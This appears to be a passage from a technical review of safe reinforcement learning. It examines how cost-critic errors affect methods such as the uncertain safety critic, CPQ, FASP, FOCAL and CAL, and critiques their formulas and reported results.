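The slope shrinks only if the estimate for a safe action rises more than the estimate for a dangerous one, for example from 1 to 8 while the dangerous one rises from 9 to 10. Raising every estimate by the same amount would not cause this problem, because the differences between actions would stay the same. A cap on the estimates also shrinks the slope. In Bharadhwaj and colleagues' method, actions with true failure probabilities of 0.2 and 0.9 both get an estimate of 1 if the penalty adds 0.8 or more.

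Bethell and colleagues compared three critics' cost maps with the true map on CarGoal2, where a car-like robot must reach a goal among 20 hazards. Lower values are better in every row.

| Error | Plain critic | Conservative critic | Uncertain safety critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of the cost map (mean squared error) | 0.58 | 1.95 | 0.10 |
| Contrast between safe and hazardous areas | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
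| Concentration of predicted hazards | 2.50 | 3.02 | 2.16 |

The conservative critic had clearly the worst slopes, and the uncertain safety critic, the paper's own method, had the best. The reported reduction of about 83% is relative to the plain critic.

These figures do not show that the conservative map was flat. A completely flat map would have an error equal to the average squared slope of the true map. The table does not include that value, so 1.95 could equally reflect steep slopes in the wrong places. The conservative critic also had the lowest contrast error, which would be surprising if its map blurred safe and hazardous areas together. The reversed penalty can create false slopes on its own. In the car example, it separates accelerating from braking by 2.22 even if both are equally safe.

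The conservative critic in this test also differed from Bharadhwaj and colleagues' original. Bethell and colleagues built it into DDPG and used graded costs instead of a single failure signal. The original algorithm limited each policy update, which tends to keep the policy near recent data and the penalty small. DDPG has no such limit, so the objection may apply more strongly to off-policy methods than to the original algorithm.

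### The uncertain safety critic

To avoid raising costs everywhere, Bethell and colleagues weight the penalty by how unsure the critic is. For each stored action, they calculate a value, u, that measures how strongly the critic's parameters would respond to that example compared with the rest of the batch. A high u means that the batch contains little similar data. The weight is log(1 + u), doubled if the action's estimated cost is above the batch average. An action with u = 9 has a weight of 2.3, or 4.6 if doubled, while one with u = 0.1 has a weight of at most 0.19.

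A refinement step then takes the most uncertain examples and trains the critic towards an average of the costs of nearby examples, giving closer ones more weight. It also penalises large changes from the critic's previous estimates.

The printed formula for the penalty does not match this purpose. In simplified notation, it adds

½ũ[log Σ exp(z(s, a′)) − z(s, a)]

to the critic's loss. Here ũ is the weight, z is the estimated cost after subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the standard deviation, a is the stored action, and the actions a′ are random samples. Training minimises the loss, which lowers the estimates for the sampled actions and raises the one for the stored action. Bharadhwaj and colleagues' penalty does the opposite. With two sampled actions at z = 2 and z = 0, about 88% of the downward push falls on the one that looks more dangerous.

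According to the text beneath the formula, the loss should be higher when the sampled actions look safer than the stored one, which would require the opposite sign. The same formula appears in the shorter version that Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026) published at the AAMAS conference, also titled *Safe But Not Sorry*. The sign may be only a printing error, since the paper's map for the conservative critic shows high costs everywhere, so at least that implementation seems to have raised them. The sign in their released code determines what the experiments tested.

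The refinement step may have a similar problem. The printed target averages the neighbours' costs using the symbol for single-step cost, but the critic estimates all future cost. With a steady cost of 0.2 per step and γ = 0.99, the discounted future cost is 20, so training towards 0.2 would lower the estimate sharply. If both formulas describe what the code does, the method lowers cost estimates where the critic is uncertain, and its accurate slopes are not evidence for targeted caution.

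### Costs and success rates in the uncertain critic's tests

*Safe But Not Sorry* reports about 40% fewer safety violations in its abstract. Bethell and colleagues specify in the 2026 version that the "nearly 40%" reduction on CarButton1 is relative to DDPG without a constraint. On that task, average cost during training was 9.50 for DDPG and 6.02 for the new method, the uncertain critic, a reduction of 37%. The plain critic's cost was 5.96 and the conservative critic's was 5.57, so the new method was slightly less safe than both, and all three exceeded the budget of 5. The new method did earn more reward, 6.38 compared with 5.12 for the plain critic and 5.48 for the conservative critic.

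After training, each method had ten test runs per task. Success means reaching the goal or pressing the correct button.

| Method | CarGoal2: cost | CarButton1: cost | CarButton1: success | CarButton2: cost | CarButton2: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, no constraint | 41.8 | 71.4 | 90% | 31.3 | 100% |
| CPO | 21.5 | 43.7 | 100% | 47.3 | 100% |
| Plain critic | 31.2 | 0 | 50% | 0 | 0% |
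| Conservative critic | 27.0 | 7.9 | 70% | 14.1 | 80% |
| Uncertain critic, no refinement | 26.3 | 22.2 | 100% | 24.0 | 100% |
| Uncertain critic | 20.3 | 15.9 | 100% | 13.6 | 100% |

The success rates support the claim that the other two critics made agents too cautious on the button tasks. The plain critic's agent incurred no cost on CarButton2 but never pressed the correct button. But success alone is a weak test of a safety method, because CPO also succeeded every time at much higher cost. On CarButton1, the uncertain critic succeeded in three more runs than the conservative critic but had twice the average cost. The paper credits the uncertain critic with the highest reward of all methods on that task, but the version without refinement earned more, 7.65 against 6.41.

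Ten runs are also too few to rank the methods on CarGoal2, where the gap of 6.7 between the uncertain and conservative critics has a standard error of about 10. On the easier CarGoal1, one run with a cost of 7 and nine with no cost would produce the uncertain critic's average cost of 0.7 and standard deviation of 2.1.

The table may mix two cost scales. The appendix sets the cost of touching a hazard at 0.2, which would give averages over ten runs in steps of 0.02. But every average for the navigation tasks is a multiple of 0.1, as it would be if each contact cost 1. On CarGoal2, where the critic's slopes were most accurate, the reported cost of 20.3 is about four times the budget of 5. On the training scale of 0.2 per contact, it would be about 4.1, within the budget, and the conservative critic's 27.0 would be 5.4, just above it.

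The half-cheetah test does not have this ambiguity, because each step above the speed limit has a cost of 1. The uncertain critic's average cost was 0.2, twice the budget of 0.1, but that is only two steps over the limit in ten runs.

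## Tests where new data cannot quickly correct the critic

An agent that interacts with its environment can find out that it has underestimated an action's cost by trying the action. Suppose a simulated car has a cost limit of 10, and its critic estimates the cost of accelerating at a junction as 6 when the true value is 12. If each attempt closes a tenth of the remaining gap, the estimate passes the limit after 11 attempts and the policy starts to avoid the action. An agent that learns from a fixed dataset cannot try the action during training. If the dataset has no examples of accelerating there, no observed cost corrects the estimate, and it may still be 6 when the car is first deployed.

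An agent trained on a fixed dataset also cannot use the remedy that worked for Safe SLAC, which was to set the multiplier from the measured cost of recent episodes. It has no episodes from its current policy, so it must use the critic both to compare actions and to judge whether the policy meets the limit.

Most offline experiments use DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning), a collection of recorded simulator runs, some safe and some unsafe. Researchers train a policy on the recordings, then run it in the simulator. They divide its average cost per episode by the limit, so a normalised cost above 1 is a violation. They also scale reward so that 0 is the lowest episode reward in the dataset and 1 is the highest.

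### Constraints Penalized Q-learning

Xu, Zhan and Zhu introduced Constraints Penalized Q-learning (CPQ) in 2022, and it is a common baseline for later offline methods. *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes CPQ as assigning high costs to unsafe actions and to actions missing from the data. CPQ then updates the reward critic only where the estimated cost is acceptable.

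Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, ran CPQ, which is pessimistic about unfamiliar actions, on 26 DSRL tasks. It met the cost limit on 12 tasks, but its pessimism kept its normalised reward at or below zero on all of them, so it earned no more than the worst recorded episode. On the other 14 tasks, its cost was between 1.3 and 40 times the limit despite this pessimism.

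These results depend heavily on who runs the algorithm. On the hopper's speed-limit task, with a limit of 10, Keswani and colleagues measured a normalised cost of 15.0 for CPQ, while Guo and colleagues measured 0. On the half-cheetah, Keswani and colleagues measured 2.6 and Guo and colleagues measured 14.7. A new method's advantage over CPQ in a single paper is therefore weak evidence that the method is better.

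### Generating actions to be pessimistic about

Tao, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation*, propose a method called FASP, which generates examples of dangerous and unfamiliar behaviour and trains the critics to rate them badly. It works in four steps:

1. FASP scores each recorded step by the highest discounted cost that follows it in the recording. With their discount of 0.95 and threshold of 0.5, a step counts as unsafe if a cost of 1 follows within about 14 steps.
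2. A generative model learns to produce pairs of states and actions that resemble the data, given a score and the cost still to come in the episode. A classifier picks out the unsafe pairs. To get unfamiliar pairs, FASP gives the model scores and costs just outside the recorded range and keeps the pairs that the model reconstructs poorly.
3. The cost critic fits its usual targets, but its average estimate over the generated pairs must be at least a set threshold. The reward critic's average estimate over the same pairs must be at most a second threshold.
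4. The policy and its multiplier train on these critics in the usual Lagrangian way.

The constraint in step 3 applies to an average, so it can hold while some dangerous actions still look cheap. With a threshold of 10, four generated actions with estimates of 2, 10, 14 and 14 satisfy it. Tao and colleagues prove a stronger result for a critic that stores each estimate separately. There, each update adds

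(w/2) × (the pair's share of the generated data) / (its share of the recorded data)

to the usual target, where w is the weight on the constraint. If w is 2 and a pair makes up 1% of the generated data and 0.1% of the recordings, its estimate rises by 10. A large enough w lifts every generated pair above the threshold. But the formula divides by the pair's share of the recordings, which is zero for an action that the dataset lacks, so the proof does not cover the actions for which the method is most needed.

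The reward penalty is meant to make any unsafe action look worse than any safe one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ is 0.99 and the violation is 14 steps away, the second threshold must be below about −0.15. The printed loss for the reward critic has the wrong sign, so it would raise the estimates for unsafe actions. This is probably a misprint, since the text and the proof both describe lowering them.

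FASP stayed within the cost limit on all nine DSRL running, circling and speed-limit tasks in the main comparison. Its normalised cost averaged 0.08 and never exceeded 0.21, and its reward averaged 0.72. A method that generates actions with a transformer earned a slightly higher reward, 0.74, but its average cost was 1.11. CPQ broke the limit on four of the nine tasks. In a separate test with driving data, FASP also stayed within the limit when it learned from only a quarter of the recordings, while a policy that imitated only the safe recordings exceeded it.

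None of the ablations removes the pessimistic critics. The closest varies how far ahead FASP looks when it labels a step as unsafe:

| Steps ahead | Car circling: cost | Car circling: reward | Point goal: cost | Point goal: reward | Ant speed limit: cost | Ant speed limit: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.40 | 1.03 | 4.50 | 0.97 | 2.66 | 1.21 |
| 6 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.13 | 0.83 | 1.22 | 0.89 |
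| 14 | 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.83 |
| 24 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

With a one-step horizon, FASP labels few pairs as unsafe but can still penalise unfamiliar ones. In this setting, its costs were 2.4 to 4.5 times the limit, so pessimism about unfamiliar actions was not enough to keep costs within the limit on these tasks.

The size of the effect is surprising because an accurate cost critic already accounts for future costs. With γ = 0.99, it weights a cost 14 steps away at 87% of its value, so the extra labels should add little. The critic may have underestimated these costs without the labels, or the labels may simply have made the agent more cautious, as the falling rewards suggest. Tao and colleagues did not compare the critic's estimates with measured costs, so their results do not show which explanation is correct.

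### An upper bound as the test of safety

Guo and colleagues' method, whose paper also appeared under the title *Don't Trade Off Safety*, relies first on staying close to the recorded behaviour. A diffusion model, which turns random noise into samples step by step, learns which actions the recorded policy would take. The method then trains a simpler policy and penalises it for moving away from the diffusion model's actions. The cost critics' training includes a term that raises their cost estimates for the learned policy's actions, much like the reversed conservative penalty.

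The method then needs to know whether the policy currently meets its limit. It takes the mean of four cost critics plus two standard deviations, averages this over states from the dataset and converts the result to a cost per episode. With a limit of 10 and their initial settings, there are three cases:

- below 8, the update only raises reward;
- between 8 and 12, it combines the reward and cost updates, after removing the parts that conflict;
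- above 12, it only lowers cost.

Suppose the critics' mean cost estimate is 7 on the episode scale. If their standard deviation is 1, the bound is 9 and the method optimizes for both reward and cost. If the standard deviation is 3, the bound is 13 and the method optimizes only for cost. If the method used the mean alone, it would optimize only for reward in both cases.

The upper bound affects when the method reduces cost, but an ordinary critic still determines the direction of the cost update. If that critic ranks actions wrongly, the update can go wrong, as it can with a multiplier set from measured costs. The penalty for departing from the recorded behaviour limits how far such an error can move the policy away from that behaviour.

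Staying close to the data does not make a policy safe if the recorded behaviour is unsafe. In Guo and colleagues' tests, policies that imitated the whole dataset had costs between 4 and 19 times the limit. They prove that the learned policy's discounted cost exceeds that of the recorded policy by at most

(c_max + γε)√(2δ)/(1 − γ)²,

where c_max is the highest cost per step, δ bounds the KL divergence between the two policies, and ε measures how much the recorded policy's actions would add to the learned policy's cost. With γ = 0.99, c_max = 1 and δ = 0.01, this is more than 1,400 even if ε is zero. The largest possible discounted cost is only 100, so the bound guarantees nothing at these values.

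The measured results were better than the bound. On four speed-limit tasks with a limit of 10, the normalised costs were 0.89 for the ant, 0 for the half-cheetah, 0.79 for the hopper and 0.30 for the two-legged walker, with rewards between 0.68 and 0.88. The method also stayed within limits of 20 and 30.

Guo and colleagues varied the limit and the strength of the pull towards recorded behaviour, but they never replaced the upper bound with the critics' mean, so their results do not show how much the bound contributed. They also describe a variant that checks the policy's cost in a limited number of new episodes, but do not say which version produced the main results. If it was this variant, measured costs could have corrected the same errors in the critics' estimates that the upper bound was meant to guard against.

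### How critic error enters the policy update

Keswani and colleagues model the critic's error and prove how strongly it affects two kinds of policy update. Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) copies the actions in the dataset but gives more weight to those the critic rates highly. The weight is exp(A/τ), where A is the action's advantage (how much better it is than the state's estimated value) and τ is a temperature that sets how selective the copying is. Their own method, FOCAL, instead shifts actions in the direction the critic rates as better and penalizes moving away from the recorded action.

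The theorem considers one recorded transition and asks how the update would vary if the critic were trained many times. For AWR, it assumes that the error in A is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Let v be the change to the policy's parameters that makes the recorded action more likely. The average update then differs from the correct one by

‖v‖ e^(A/τ) × |e^(μ/τ + σ²/2τ²) − 1|,

and its variance is

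‖v‖² e^(2A/τ) × e^(2μ/τ + σ²/τ²) × (e^(σ²/τ²) − 1),

where A is now the true advantage.

For FOCAL, the error need not be normal. It has mean μ(s, a) and a finite variance σ²(s, a), both of which may differ between actions. The proof also assumes a policy with a fixed amount of Gaussian noise that responds smoothly to changes in its parameters. Let η be the weight on the critic's gradient and F the total Fisher information, which measures how strongly the generated actions depend on those parameters. Then

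- the average update differs from the correct one by at most η√F × √(variance of μ(s, a) across the generated actions);
- the variance of the update is at most η²F × the average of σ²(s, a) over those actions.

The difference matters most when errors are large compared with the temperature. The table applies the formulas to errors with mean zero. The last column shows how FOCAL's bound grows from 1 in the first row.

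| σ/τ | Average AWR weight, relative to the correct weight | Variance of the AWR update, relative to the squared correct update | Growth in FOCAL's variance bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.13 | 0.36 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 4.7 | 4 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 2,926 | 16 |

AWR can therefore let a few overrated actions dominate an update. The theorem compares growth rates and does not show that FOCAL's variance is always lower, because F may be large. It also applies to AWR with unlimited weights, whereas practical versions cap them. A cap bounds the variance but gives every action that reaches it the same weight.

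The bound on FOCAL's bias is zero when μ is the same for every action, in line with the earlier argument about constant errors. Errors that differ between actions can still bias the update. Low variance means only that repeated training would give similar updates, which could all be wrong in the same way.

AWR gives weight only to recorded actions, a protection that the theorem does not measure. A gradient update can produce new actions, whose estimates may be worse. Keswani and colleagues limit this risk with a second result, which bounds the distance between the recorded action and the training target by half of η times the critic's steepest slope. But the limit on danger that they derive from this result applies only to estimated danger and does not bound the error in that estimate.

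They tested the two updates on a speed-limited ant and a circling drone, keeping the critics the same and capping the AWR weights. The AWR version's cost varied more during training and exceeded the limit at several points, while FOCAL's stayed below it. This supports the theorem's practical relevance, but the evidence comes from only two tasks and three runs per version.

### Errors in FOCAL's hazard critic

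FOCAL uses a "hazard critic", which estimates the worst future violation instead of the sum of future costs. The target is −1 if no violation is ahead, and an estimate of zero or less counts as safe. Keswani and colleagues note that taking the lowest estimate over all possible actions would underestimate the hazard, so they train the critic towards the lower estimates among recorded actions only. To act, the agent generates 16 candidate actions, discards those the critic rates unsafe and takes the one with the highest estimated reward. If the critic rates none of them safe, the agent takes the one with the lowest estimated hazard.

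FOCAL's average cost was within the limit on all 26 tasks, but at least one training run exceeded the limit. On the harder car navigation task, the three runs had a mean normalised cost of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 1.10. Because costs cannot be negative, one run must have had a cost of about 1.9, nearly twice the limit.

Keswani and colleagues also ran a test that comes closer to measuring critic error than anything in the other two offline studies. They looked at steps that were followed by a violation later in the episode and counted how often the critic had rated the chosen action safe. It did so at 12.5% of these steps for a circling car, 22.1% for a circling ant and 25.7% for a running drone. It also made the opposite mistake, rating the action unsafe at 22% to 32% of the steps with no later violation.

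Not all of these were errors. An action may have been safe when the agent took it, and a later mistake may have caused the violation. The steps within an episode are also closely related. The drone's figures imply about 540 steps before a violation, which could come from as few as three of its 20 test episodes.

Keswani and colleagues varied the number of candidates from 1 to 64 on five tasks and found no sign that more candidates let more mistaken estimates through, the risk shown in the earlier example of passing a limit by chance. As the number rose, the hopper's normalised cost fell from 0.40 to 0 and the walker's from 0.50 to 0.31, while the other three tasks had no cost at any setting. Having more candidates evidently helped the agent find safe actions more than it let unsafe ones through. However, none of these five tasks was among the three whose error rates are given above.

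Keswani and colleagues also trained FOCAL on the 20% of recordings with the lowest cost, to see whether it could cope with fewer examples of violations. It incurred no cost on any of three speed-limit tasks, though its reward was lower for the ant and the hopper. These recordings still had an average cost of 10 to 19 per episode, so the critic had plenty of violations to learn from. The test does not cover a hazard that is missing from the data.

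### One policy update a week

All the offline results above come from simulators, and Tao and colleagues leave real robots to future work. Evidence from real systems is also scarce for online methods, although SOOPER was tested on a race car.

Wu and colleagues tested CAL, their method with a pessimistic ensemble, on a real advertising platform where new data could correct the critic only slowly. Advertisers set a target return on investment and a maximum payment, and the platform bid for advertising slots on their behalf. The agent multiplied each bid by a factor it chose between 0.5 and 1.5, aiming to maximise the advertisers' total payments while keeping each advertiser's return above the target.

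The experiment lasted four weeks and produced 204.8 million bidding records from 47,244 advertisers. The policy stayed fixed for a week at a time while the platform collected 51.2 million records, and then trained on a sample of the records so far. A policy that overrated certain bids could therefore repeat the mistake for a week. Each advertiser switched between policies trained by different algorithms, which reduced the effect of differences between advertisers.

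The table shows the percentage of violations of the target return. CUP is an on-policy method, and the other three baselines are those used in CAL's off-policy benchmark comparison.

| Week | WCSAC | CVPO | CUP | SAC-PIDLag | CAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.4 | 31.7 | 31.9 | 32.3 | 30.6 |
| 2 | 25.5 | 23.4 | 22.6 | 25.8 | 23.0 |
| 3 | 22.6 | 21.4 | 20.9 | 23.1 | 18.2 |
| 4 | 22.7 | 20.5 | 19.5 | 23.1 | 17.3 |

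CAL had the lowest rate only in weeks 3 and 4. Its payments were the highest every week, so it did not reduce violations simply by making the platform bid less. In week 4, its payments were 226 on the platform's scale, against 96 for CUP and 58 for SAC-PIDLag. Wu and colleagues rescaled these figures for confidentiality, so the ratios between them may mean little. WCSAC's payments in week 3 were exactly zero, which suggests that the rescaling also subtracted a baseline.

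The violation rate fell for every method, so pessimism cannot explain all of CAL's improvement. CAL's advantage appeared only after the platform had collected at least two weeks of data. In week 1, when new data had had the least chance to correct the critic, all five methods were within two percentage points of each other. If pessimism protected the agent from uncorrected errors, one would expect a clearer advantage that week.

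In this experiment, Wu and colleagues did not test CAL without the pessimistic estimate or compare the critics' estimates with the returns that advertisers received. Such a comparison would have had to cover both critics, because the constraint on this task used the ratio of the reward and cost estimates, and an error in either could have loosened it. More than one in six outcomes still violated the target in week 4, and the data do not show how many of those violations came from critic error.
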